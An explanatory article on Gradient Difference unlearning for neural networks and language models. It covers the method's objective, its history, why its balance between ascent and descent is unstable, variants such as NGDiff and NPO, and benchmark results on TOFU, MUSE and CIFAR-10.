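# Gradient Difference unlearning: gradient ascent on data to forget, ordinary training on data to keep

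## What is Gradient Difference unlearning, and where did it come from?

Gradient Difference, usually called GradDiff, is a method for making a trained machine-learning model forget chosen parts of its training data. It trains the model a little further on two sets of examples at once. It runs training in reverse on the examples to forget, so that the model's predictions on them get worse, and trains in the ordinary way on the examples to keep, to prevent its other predictions from getting worse too. The method belongs to machine unlearning, a field that seeks to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers mostly use GradDiff as a baseline, a simple method that new ones are expected to beat. In November 2026, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* still used it this way, testing it on large language models alongside several newer methods.

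A neural network computes its output using many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example. For a language model, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training, or gradient descent, takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent takes steps along the gradient to raise the loss.

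Developers may want a model to forget training examples because of the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, or because the examples are outdated, mislabeled, poisoned or carry harmful biases (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*). The forget set contains the examples whose influence must be removed. The retain set contains the examples on which the model should keep performing well, and in most experiments it is the rest of the training data.

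The sure way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, but this takes a lot of compute and must be repeated for every deletion request. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books, gives the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart when the law allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot handle both with one retraining. Most unlearning methods therefore start from the existing weights and try to match the retrained model's behavior with less compute.

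A model that behaves like the retrained one may still do well on the forget set. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, retrained an image classifier without 100 pictures from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The new model still labelled about four in five of the missing pictures correctly, because it had learned the class from its other pictures. Getting all 100 wrong would have been over-unlearning, which can reveal that someone deleted data.

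### The objective

Write F(θ) for the average loss on the forget set of a model with weights θ, and R(θ) for its average loss on the retain set. GradDiff starts from the trained weights and minimises

−F(θ) + λ R(θ)

where λ, the retain weight, is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. Making −F smaller means making the forget loss larger. Each step thus adds a little of the gradient of F to the weights and subtracts λ times as much of the gradient of R. Both terms are averages, so a large retain set does not outvote a small forget set merely by its size.

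Without the retain term, only gradient ascent on the forget set remains, a weaker baseline called NegGrad (for "negative gradient"). Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, explain that raising the loss on the forgotten examples also raises it on retained examples that resemble them. A model that unlearns one novelist's biography by ascent alone may well lose knowledge of other novelists too, and the retain term is meant to counteract this.

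The retrained model is the target, but it does not appear in the formula. The original weights serve only as the starting point for training. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026), a theoretical analysis, calls GradDiff a heuristic and notes that it lacks a term to anchor the solution to the pre-trained model. The forget loss also has no upper bound, which is one source of the method's instability. In practice, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data determine how far the forgetting goes.

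The databases paper, which studies neural networks that estimate query results inside database systems, gives the objective in a second form:

β R(θ) − (1 − β) F(θ)

Here a single number β between 0 and 1 sets the balance. At β = 1 the ascent disappears, leaving only fine-tuning (further ordinary training) on the retain set, and at β = 0 the method is NegGrad. Dividing the first form by 1 + λ gives the second, with β = λ/(1 + λ). A retain weight of 1 therefore corresponds to β = 0.5, and a retain weight of 400 to β = 400/401, or about 0.9975.

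The conversion matters when comparing papers because most of the useful range of λ falls within the last few hundredths of β. A β of 0.95 means a retain weight of 19, and 0.99 means 99. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ also divides its gradient by 1 + λ, so under plain gradient descent the two forms need different learning rates to take the same step. The factor makes little difference with an optimiser such as AdamW, which scales its updates by the size of recent gradients. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports the same one-number form for language models and attributes it to Bu and colleagues. It calls the midpoint of that form, 0.5, "vanilla gradient difference".

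### One training step

The best-known recipe for language models comes from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark about people who do not exist. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on them. Since the authors are fictitious, the models can have learned about them nowhere else. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the pairs. A GradDiff step goes like this:

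1. Take a question-answer pair from the forget set, give the model the question, and compute its loss on the tokens of the answer.
2. Draw one pair at random from the retain set and compute the loss on its answer in the same way.
3. Subtract the forget loss from the retain loss. The retain weight is 1, so neither loss gets a multiplier.
4. Compute the gradient of this difference and accumulate it over a batch, with an effective batch size of 32 pairs.
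5. Move the weights one small step down the accumulated gradient, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001.

The run ends after five epochs, and an epoch here means one pass through the forget set, however large the retain set may be.

GradDiff draws one retain pair for each forget pair to limit computation. Maini and colleagues require the work of unlearning to grow only in proportion to the forget set, because a company with a huge training corpus and one deletion request should not have to go through the corpus again. To forget two authors, GradDiff passes five times over 40 pairs, so it draws at most 200 of the 3,960 retain pairs, about 5 per cent. Any protection for the other 95 per cent has to come from their similarity to the pairs that were drawn.

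Later work has largely kept the equal weighting. *SIMU* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, write the objective without a multiplier, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* sets the weights on both terms to 1.0. A weight of 1 is the default when the objective is written as a plain difference of two losses, so its common use doesn't show that it is the right value.

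GradDiff adds the two losses together before every step, while some other methods alternate between them. The best-known of these is SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues proposed in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to stay close to the original's predictions on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues found the combined objective hard to optimise because the loss oscillated, so they alternated an epoch of updates on the forget set with an epoch on the retain set. They added some extra retain updates at the end to repair the remaining damage.

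The two schemes are easy to confuse because both use ascent and descent on the same two sets. GradDiff sums the losses, so opposing parts of the two gradients cancel before the weights change. Alternation applies the full ascent update first, then starts descent from the changed weights. The results are nearly the same for a few tiny steps but may differ over whole epochs.

KL minimisation is a closely related method that appears alongside GradDiff in many comparisons. Both use gradient ascent on the forget set, but GradDiff trains on the correct answers for retain examples, while KL minimisation penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions on them. The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

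### Names and origins

Reversing the gradient for unwanted examples goes back at least to Golatkar and colleagues. They proposed adding carefully shaped noise to the weights and compared this method with four simple baselines, one of which they named "Negative Gradient". Their two descriptions of this baseline differ. In the body of the paper, they write that it fine-tunes the model on the whole training set, moving in the direction of increasing loss for the forget samples, but in the caption of the results table they write that it fine-tunes on the forget set only.

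The caption describes NegGrad, but the body describes GradDiff without naming it. If training runs over all the data and flips the sign for forget examples, every example counts equally, so the retain weight λ is the number of retain examples divided by the number of forget examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kurmanji and colleagues, who follow the earlier paper's set-up, the 100 forgotten images make up 0.25 per cent of the data, so λ would be 399. This is equivalent to β = 0.9975 and almost the same as the retain weight of 400 above.

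The results from Golatkar and colleagues fit the version in their body text better. After Negative Gradient on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier still made no errors on the retained images, and its error on fresh test images fell from 14.4 to 13.4 per cent. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set lowered test error to 13.5 per cent, and ascent on 100 images alone seems unlikely to improve a classifier by the same amount as ordinary training. The classifier also still made no errors on the 100 images, as one might expect if about 400 ordinary examples accompanied each reversed one. When the forget set was a whole class, a tenth of the data, the error on it rose to 100 per cent. The evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that somebody had run the GradDiff objective by 2019.

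Later work adopted the caption's version. Kurmanji and colleagues write that previous work had considered a weaker baseline, which used a negative gradient on the forget set only. They fine-tune on both the forget and retain sets, negating the gradient for the forget examples, and call this NegGrad+, "our proposed enhancement over the NegGrad baseline". They tuned NegGrad+ as carefully as SCRUB, which still performed better overall. They also urged others to report NegGrad+, which was useful advice because an untuned baseline is easy to beat.

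Choi and Na (2023) also take this step in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*. They wanted face-recognition models to forget particular people while still performing their original task, such as estimating age. Their "Advanced NegGrad" uses the joint loss of fine-tuning and NegGrad in the same training batches, and they present it as their own simple adjustment. They compare it with SCRUB and other methods, but do not mention NegGrad+ in their main text.

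The name Gradient Difference comes from work on language models, which also credits a different source for the method. Maini and colleagues use the name and cite "Liu et al., 2022", which their reference list identifies as Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*. *GUARD* (2025), which shortens the name to GD, and *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), which shortens it to GDiff, also cite "Liu et al., 2022" for the method. *SIMU* and *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* cite a 2022 Liu paper together with other work. *MUSE* treats the retain loss as an optional addition to two of its forgetting methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. It calls this addition "Gradient Descent on the Retain Set" and credits Liu and colleagues, TOFU and a third paper. It calls the combination with gradient ascent GA_GDR, while *SIEVE* uses the name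 GA Diff. Papers that use the name NegGrad+ tend to credit other work. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), for example, credits Kurmanji and colleagues, and traces gradient ascent itself to a 2021 paper by Graves and colleagues.

The text of the 2022 paper contains no objective of this kind. Liu and colleagues study continual learning, in which a system learns tasks one after another and generally loses access to the old data. In their version, the user tells the system whether to remember each task permanently, learn it temporarily, or forget it. They give the example of a household robot that helps its owner through a course of medical treatment. The owner later wants no sign of the treatment left when a friend visits.

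For each provisional task, their system copies its main network and trains the copy on the new task, along with a small store of examples. If the user decides to keep the task, the system merges the copy's knowledge back into the main network. If the user decides to forget it, the system deletes the copy and the stored examples. The main network never learned the task, so the unlearning is exact and requires no gradient ascent. However, the method needs enough memory to hold a full extra network for every provisional task.

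Two passages describe something close to GradDiff. The first gives a standard formula from continual learning, a weighted sum of the loss on a new task and the loss on stored examples from old ones, but training lowers both terms. The second explains how Liu and colleagues adapt two existing methods, used as baselines, to forget a task. They drop the task's stored examples, keep rehearsing the other tasks, and train the model towards uniform predictions on the forgotten one. This combines forgetting with retention, but it steers the model towards a fixed target, whereas GradDiff raises the loss without limit. A routine in the paper's linked code repository could explain the credit, but the text doesn't describe one.

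The paper does discuss the aim of making a model as wrong as possible on removed data. It attributes this aim to a 2021 paper by Shibata and colleagues and rejects it on privacy grounds. Suppose a model has learned task A and task B, which helps with A, and the user then asks it to forget A. A model that had learned only B would do fairly well on A. If the model that was asked to forget A answers at random, an observer can tell that it once knew A and was made to forget it.

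Liu and colleagues tested this on four image benchmarks by measuring how often an unlearned model's outputs stayed within the range of variation among models that had never learned the forgotten task. The rate was 92 to 100 per cent for their own method. For Shibata and colleagues' method, it was zero on three benchmarks and 48 per cent on the fourth. Liu and colleagues did not test GradDiff, but its forget term has the same aim as the approach they reject.

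## Why is the balance between ascent and descent hard to keep?

GradDiff subtracts the forget loss from the retain loss, and the two terms behave differently in training. The retain loss starts near its minimum of zero, and its gradient becomes large only after the model has begun to fail on the retain set. The forget loss has no upper bound, and its gradient grows as the model forgets. Even if the two gradients were equally strong, the balance would be hard to keep, because the forget set and the retain set usually have much in common, and changing the model's predictions on one changes them on the other.

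### Ascent that does not fade

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p. At a probability of 0.99, the loss and the gradient are both 0.01. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the gradient is 0.99. The change in the weights also depends on the rest of the network, but it scales with this gradient.

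Ordinary training is stable because the gradient shrinks as the model gets the token right. During ascent on a memorised forget set, the gradient instead starts small and grows about a hundredfold by the time the token's probability has fallen to 0.01. After that, it stays close to 1. A further fall in probability to 0.0001 doubles the loss to 9.2 but hardly changes the gradient, so nothing in the forget term marks the point where the model has forgotten enough.

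A retain token at probability 0.99 produces a gradient of magnitude only 0.01 on its own logit. With a retain weight of 1, a forget token at probability 0.01 produces a gradient 99 times as large. The retain gradient becomes comparable only once the model has lost much of its confidence on the retain examples, which is the damage the retain term was supposed to prevent.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) makes the same calculation for the logit. Gradient ascent alone has no stationary point, a set of weights where the gradient is zero and training could settle. In the paper's experiments, the retain loss exploded within tens of steps and the model's output turned to noise. GradDiff's forget term pushes with the same undiminished force, but the retain term can hold the model at a stationary point, which the paper places at the edge of a cliff.

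Whether the objective has a lower bound depends on the model and the data. If a network can drive a forget token's probability towards zero while its retain loss stays finite, then −F + λR can decrease without limit, whatever the retain weight λ. If the forget and retain sets were identical, the objective would be (λ − 1)F, which has a lower bound when λ is above 1, is zero everywhere when λ equals 1, and has no lower bound when λ is below 1. Large networks can usually distinguish forget examples from retain examples, so they are probably closer to the first case.

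### Changing the weight, the gradients or the loss

A larger retain weight multiplies the retain gradient by a constant, but the imbalance changes during training. In the example above, it grows from 1:1 at the start to 99:1 later, so a weight large enough to keep the model stable at that point may prevent forgetting from starting. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller step size for the forget updates, a fraction c of the retain step size. For small steps, this amounts to a retain weight of 1/c and has the same limitation.

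Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, propose normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), which resets the balance at every step. Write g_R and g_F for the gradients of the retain and forget losses, ‖g‖ for the length of a gradient, and η for the learning rate. The update is

θ_new = θ − η (g_R/‖g_R‖ − g_F/‖g_F‖)

Dividing each gradient by its own length makes both contribute equally to the update. The update then points in the same direction as GradDiff's with a retain weight of ‖g_F‖/‖g_R‖. This weight is 99 when the forget gradient g_F is 99 times as long as the retain gradient g_R.

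If φ is the angle between the two gradients, a small step lowers the retain loss by about η‖g_R‖(1 − cos φ) and raises the forget loss by about η‖g_F‖(1 − cos φ). Both losses therefore move in the intended direction unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, in which case the update is zero. GradDiff with a fixed weight has no such guarantee. To keep the steps small enough, Bu and colleagues reset the learning rate every ten steps. They measure the retain loss at the current weights and one step to either side, fit a parabola through the three values, and set the learning rate to reach the parabola's lowest point.

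The test used five language models, each trained to forget a tenth of the TOFU data. The first number in each table cell is the overlap between the model's output and the true text of the forget set (lower is better), and the second is the same measure for answers to questions from the retain set (higher is better). Both were 1.00 before unlearning.

| Model | GradDiff, retain weight 9 | GradDiff, retain weight 1 | NGDiff |
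|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

With a retain weight of 9 on all five models, GradDiff erased the forget set from two, but the other three still reproduced most or all of it. NGDiff erased it from all five, although on Falcon-1B it did no better than the fixed weight. Most of the gain seems to come from NGDiff's normalisation. With a hand-tuned learning rate, NGDiff still scored 0.61 on Phi-1.5's retain questions, about twice the score of equal weighting. On MUSE's news articles, NGDiff and equally weighted GradDiff both cut Llama2-7B's verbatim recall from 0.56 to about 0.04, but utility fell from 0.65 to 0.56 with NGDiff and to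 0.28 with GradDiff.

Lower recall of the forget set always improves these scores, which don't include a comparison with a retrained model. NGDiff also leaves the forget loss unbounded. It normalises the forget gradient to length 1 however much the model has already forgotten, so it corrects the balance but provides no stopping point.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the forget loss itself. It adapts a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse answer. Let p be the model's current probability for a whole forget-set answer, p₀ the original model's probability for it, and b a positive constant. As Bu and colleagues write it, the loss is

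−(2/b) ln σ(−b ln(p/p₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

As p approaches zero, this loss falls toward zero and can go no lower. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) describes NPO as weighted gradient ascent, and differentiating the formula gives a weight of 2p^b/(p^b + p₀^b). The weight starts at 1, where NPO and plain ascent take the same step, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

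The constant b determines how soon the weight shrinks. If the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the weight is 0.02 when b is 1 but 0.77 when b is 0.1. The weight shrinks sooner for longer answers because their tokens' log-probabilities add up. If the probability of every token in a 20-token answer fell from 0.99 to 0.01, the weight would be about 0.0002 even with b at 0.1.

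A bounded forget loss doesn't protect the retain set by itself. In tests by Bu and colleagues, NPO without a retain term reduced Phi-1.5's score on retain questions to zero. Adding a retain term can help, but the result also depends on b. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) trained small networks to forget handwritten digits from MNIST. With b at 0.1, NPO's weights stayed nearly uniform, and the method behaved like GradDiff with a different retain weight. SimNPO, a variant that drops the comparison with the original model, used a b of 2.5. When it had to forget a whole class of digits, its weights fell to about 0.0001, which switched off the forget term and left the model close to the retrained one. Each method behaved like the other when their b values were swapped.

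### When the two sets are related

None of these remedies removes the overlap between the forget set and the retain set. *How Hard Can It Be?* measures this overlap by the dot product of the two gradients and proves when a small step must do harm. Suppose a developer wants each step to raise the forget loss by at least a fraction q of the most that a step of that length could. To a first approximation, the retain loss must then rise whenever the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds √(1 − q²), which is 0.8 when q is 0.6. A developer who accepts slower forgetting can tolerate more overlap between the two sets, which is why NGDiff can guarantee progress on both losses but not how much.

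A step that spares the retain set may still lead away from the retrained model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) first considers forget sets chosen at random. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so they are equivalent to fresh test data. The paper proves that the retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set of m examples differs from its test accuracy by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). For 500 examples and a difference of 10 percentage points, that probability is below one in 10,000. An unlearned model that does much worse on the forget set than on test data therefore fails to match the retrained model.

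Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that unlearning random sets this way always degrades the model, but the lemma doesn't prove this. The original model usually does better on its training data than on test data, so the forget loss should rise somewhat. The lemma doesn't rule out stopping at the right moment, though that moment is hard to identify.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show how hard it is in practice. They used nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images, some random and some chosen for their strong influence on the model's predictions. For each combination of forget set and settings, they produced 100 unlearned models and compared them with 100 retrained ones. For each image, they measured how much the two groups differed in how strongly they favoured the correct class over the others. They tested gradient ascent alone and a method that alternates ascent on the forget set with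 descent on the retain set within each epoch. GradDiff instead sums the two losses.

Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. When the images to forget were the most influential ones, no run showed any sign of unlearning. With 10 random images to forget, some runs of gradient ascent alone seemed to succeed, but finding them required using retrained models, which a developer would not have, to choose the learning rate and stopping time. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion".

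Descent-ascent did work in one case, with a forget set of 100 images, or 0.2 per cent of the training data. Some runs moved closer to the retrained models on that set without breaking the classifier, and they used about 25 per cent as much computation as retraining. That is a saving for a single request, but four such requests would take as much computation as retraining once for all of them.

To explain the failures, the paper turns to a form of logistic regression simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose there are 90 retain points and 10 forget points, and 20 of the retain points and 2 of the forget points lie on one axis, all with the same effect on the model's weight w for that axis. Each contributes a loss of e^(−w), a tractable stand-in for the usual logistic loss. A ridge penalty of 0.1, which adds 0.05w² to the objective, discourages large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives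 w·e^w = s/0.1, where s depends on which objective the model minimises:

| Model | s | s/0.1 | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22/100 | 2.2 | 0.897 |
| Retrained | 20/90 | 2.222 | 0.902 |
| Descent-ascent | 20/90 − 2/10 | 0.222 | 0.185 |

The axis contains 22 per cent of all points and 22.2 per cent of the retain points, so retraining on the retain points alone should raise its weight by 0.005. Descent-ascent instead lowers the weight by 0.712, because it subtracts the forget set's share from the retain set's. Every step moves the weight in the wrong direction, so stopping early only limits the harm, and leaving the model unchanged would have been better. The formula describes the summed objective, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that alternating ascent and descent in small steps gives nearly the same result, with the ridge penalty effectively doubled.

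A larger retain weight helps here, but it has to be very large. Multiplying the whole retain objective, including the ridge penalty, by λ changes s to 20/90 − 0.2/λ. Setting λ = 9 gives w = 0.853, which is still worse than the original model. The solution is closer to the retrained model than the original was only when λ is above 90, and at that weight the ascent has almost no effect.

With three forget points on the axis instead of two, descent-ascent fails differently. The original weight is 0.918 and the target is 0.902, so descent-ascent starts in the right direction. But its objective now has no stationary point, so the weight passes the target and keeps falling. Early stopping could fix this case but not the previous one, and a developer can't tell from the forget loss alone which case applies.

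Further training on the retain set can't always repair the damage either. In another small example, four positive points share a position and the model must forget two of them. Ascent on those two cancels descent on the other two, so the points at that position have no effect on the objective. The best boundary for that objective classifies 10 of the 12 retain points correctly, while the retrained model gets 11. The first boundary lies in a separate local minimum, where fine-tuning can get stuck. Choosing a different ratio of step sizes fixes this example, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that a similar one exists for any ratio. They also acknowledge that such simple models do not prove that large networks must fail the same way.

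### Where GradDiff settles when a minimum exists

Two theoretical results from 2026 describe the solution under conditions that guarantee one. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* analyses GradDiff with squared loss. It assumes independent data without heavy tails and far more examples than parameters. The retain weight must also exceed a threshold, which depends on how widely the inputs vary in the two sets and ensures a unique minimum. With high probability, the distance from the true retain-set parameters is then at most a constant times

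√(d/m) + (√(d/|F|) + δ)/λ

where d is the number of parameters, m the number of retain examples available, |F| the number of forget examples, and δ the distance between the best parameters for the two sets.

The second term comes from the ascent and shrinks as the retain weight grows. With the best weight, only √(d/m) remains, which is the error rate from fitting the m retain examples without the original model or the forget set. In simulations where the method could use 10% to 30% of 20,000 retain examples, GradDiff with a tuned weight was almost indistinguishable from that fit. But the theorem concerns the minimum of the objective, and stopping training early can preserve useful knowledge from the original weights that would be lost at the minimum.

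Zhao and colleagues derive the exact difference between GradDiff's outputs and the retrained model's for linear regression with squared loss and a ridge penalty. They use ρ for the weight of each forget example relative to each retain example. TOFU's retain weight of 1 gives the forget and retain losses equal weight, but in its smallest task the retain set is 99 times as large as the forget set, so ρ is 99.

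With a single forget example, if the retrained model's error on that example is e, GradDiff's error is e/(1 − s). Here s is ρ times the example's leverage (a measure of how unusual it is given the retain data) divided by the total number of examples. At s = 0.5 the error is twice the retrained model's, and at s = 0.9 it is ten times. GradDiff therefore over-unlearns at any positive ρ, unless the retrained model already predicts the forgotten example perfectly. At s = 1 or above, the objective has no unique minimum. The error also spreads to retain examples, more strongly to those that share directions with the forgotten one.

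For neural networks, the formula holds only approximately, and only near the retrained model. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with s = 0.1, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 or higher with the actual output differences on the forget set. Those tests started at the retrained model and moved away from it in small steps, but training from the original weights can produce a model the formula does not describe.

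The same paper shows why it is unsafe to stop when the forget loss reaches the retrained model's. When small networks had to forget a whole class of digits, four methods finished with forget losses between 4.37 and 4.40 and zero accuracy on that class. Yet the difference between their outputs on the forget set and the retrained model's was more than fifty times as large for one method as for another.

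Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the damage that unlearning on TOFU would do to a language model with about a billion parameters. Their leverage scores, computed before unlearning, partly predicted which retain examples GradDiff and two related methods would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. Simpler scores based on each example's loss or gradient did about as well, and the leverage scores could not yet predict how large the disturbance would be.

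## How well does it forget without damaging the rest of the model?

How well GradDiff works depends on the purpose of forgetting, and in 2023 Kurmanji and colleagues, who call it NegGrad+, distinguished three. To remove a bias, a developer wants the model never to repeat the labels in the forget set, so the highest possible error on that set is best. To undo the effect of wrong labels, the developer wants the model to start classifying the affected classes correctly. To protect a user's privacy, the error on the forget set should be only as high as the retrained model's, since anything higher is over-unlearning. GradDiff raises the forget loss without limit, so it suits bias removal best and privacy worst.

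Its early record on image classifiers roughly fits this. On bias removal, NegGrad+ did well in several of the 2023 tests, though less consistently than SCRUB. For the test with wrong labels, Kurmanji and colleagues took five classes of CIFAR-10 with 100 training images each, swapped the labels of half the images in two of the classes, and used the mislabelled images as the forget set. The first column of the table gives a ResNet classifier's error on new images from those two classes.

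| Model | Error on confused classes (%) | Attack accuracy after forgetting a class (%) | Attack accuracy after forgetting 100 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.0 | 71.1 | 65.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 47.5 | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| SCRUB | 19.0 | 52.2 | 78.0 |
| Retrained | 24.0 | 49.3 | 54.0 |

NegGrad+ made no errors on the retain set, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original and retrained models. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone reached 52.0 per cent, and NegGrad+'s results varied by about five points across three runs, so gradient ascent may have added little.

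The other two columns come from membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to test whether an example was in its training data. Kurmanji and colleagues trained a classifier to tell forgotten images from unseen ones using the unlearned model's loss on each image. An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The attack was about as accurate after NegGrad+ as it was on the original model.

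The attack was 78 per cent accurate against SCRUB because of over-unlearning. SCRUB's error on the 100 forgotten images became so high that they stood out more than before. Kurmanji and colleagues added a step called rewinding, which saves the model after every epoch. At the end, it measures the error on unseen images of the same class and returns to the saved model whose error on the forgotten images is closest to it. This cut the attack's accuracy from 78.0 to 58.7 per cent. Rewinding needs no retrained model and could also be used to choose when to stop GradDiff, but the 2023 comparison does not include NegGrad+ with rewinding.

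### Forget quality and model utility

A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so a simple error rate is a weaker measure of what it knows. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark of invented authors, uses two scores instead. Model utility measures how well the model retains what it should keep, and forget quality measures how closely its answers about the authors it should forget match those of a model retrained without them.

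Maini and colleagues measure model utility by asking the model about real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors. For each set, they record the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one (the ROUGE score), and how probable correct answers are relative to wrong ones. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

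Forget quality starts from the truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues compute for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. One question is which genre an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. The test uses a paraphrase of the correct answer because the model has memorised the original wording. A low ratio means that the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

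Maini and colleagues then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two sets of ratios came from the same distribution, so a high value counts as good forgetting. Pairs of models that had never seen the forgotten authors scored between 0.77 and 0.99. The original model scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against a model retrained without 20 of the authors.

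The p-value also depends on the number of questions. By the formula in the TOFU paper, the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 when the gap exceeds 0.30 for 40 questions (two authors), but only 0.10 for 400 questions (20 authors). The smallest task is therefore the most lenient, yet GradDiff failed it. In the 2024 tests, GradDiff and the three other methods all had p-values of at most 0.01 on Llama-2-7B, which corresponds to a gap of at least 0.36. On the smaller Phi-1.5, their p-values all stayed below 0.001, and doubling the run to ten epochs did not raise any of them above 0.05.

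Utility hardly changed in these runs, so the problem was that the model forgot too little. One likely reason is that five passes over 40 pairs, in batches of 32, make only about six full batches, compared with about 60 when the task is to forget 20 authors.

With more authors to forget, the damage became severe. GradDiff did better than gradient ascent alone, but its utility first fell sharply while forget quality rose, then slowly recovered while forget quality declined. The retain gradient's slow start would explain the delayed recovery, which makes GradDiff's score depend heavily on when the run ends.

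GradDiff did the most damage to knowledge similar to the forget set. When it was used to make Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors, the model's ROUGE score dropped sharply on both those authors and the other invented authors. The score fell less on real authors and barely changed on general facts, so testing only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

A model that no longer works can also score high on forget quality. The truth ratio compares two probabilities and ignores how large they are. If a model gives a right and a wrong answer a probability of 0.2 each, the ratio is 1, and it is still 1 if both probabilities fall to 0.0001. A model that was never trained on text about an author is unlikely to give the right answer a much higher probability than a wrong one, and so is a model that outputs gibberish. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on model utility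 to identify the broken models.

The truth ratio itself detects knowledge well. In *OpenUnlearning*, a software library and comparison of unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with the facts about the TOFU authors to be forgotten and 30 without them. Of 12 measures, a modified truth ratio separated the two groups best. Forget quality is weak more because it reduces the ratios to a p-value that a broken model can pass.

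### Copied text, knowledge and privacy

*MUSE*, also from 2024, uses real text and sets six criteria. Three are for the people whose data a model should forget. The model should not reproduce their text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three are for the developer. Unlearning should keep the model useful, work on large forget sets, and handle successive requests. The two tasks are to forget some BBC news articles while keeping others, and to forget the Harry Potter books while keeping fan wiki articles about them.

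The benchmark measures copying by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. It measures knowledge and utility by the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on questions about the forget and retain sets respectively. For privacy, it uses a membership inference test based on loss. Write A for the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. The leakage score is

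100 × (A for the unlearned model − A for the retrained model) / A for the retrained model

A score near zero is good. A large negative score means the model hasn't forgotten the text enough, and a large positive score indicates over-unlearning.

| Task and model | Copying | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
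| News, GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Books, original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books, ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |

On the news articles, GradDiff brought knowledge of the forget set close to the retrained model's level but halved utility, to 27.3. On the books, it removed all measured knowledge of the forget set and most of the utility, which fell to 10.7. The paper calls both results a complete loss of utility. The scores do not quite support that, though neither model would be fit for use.

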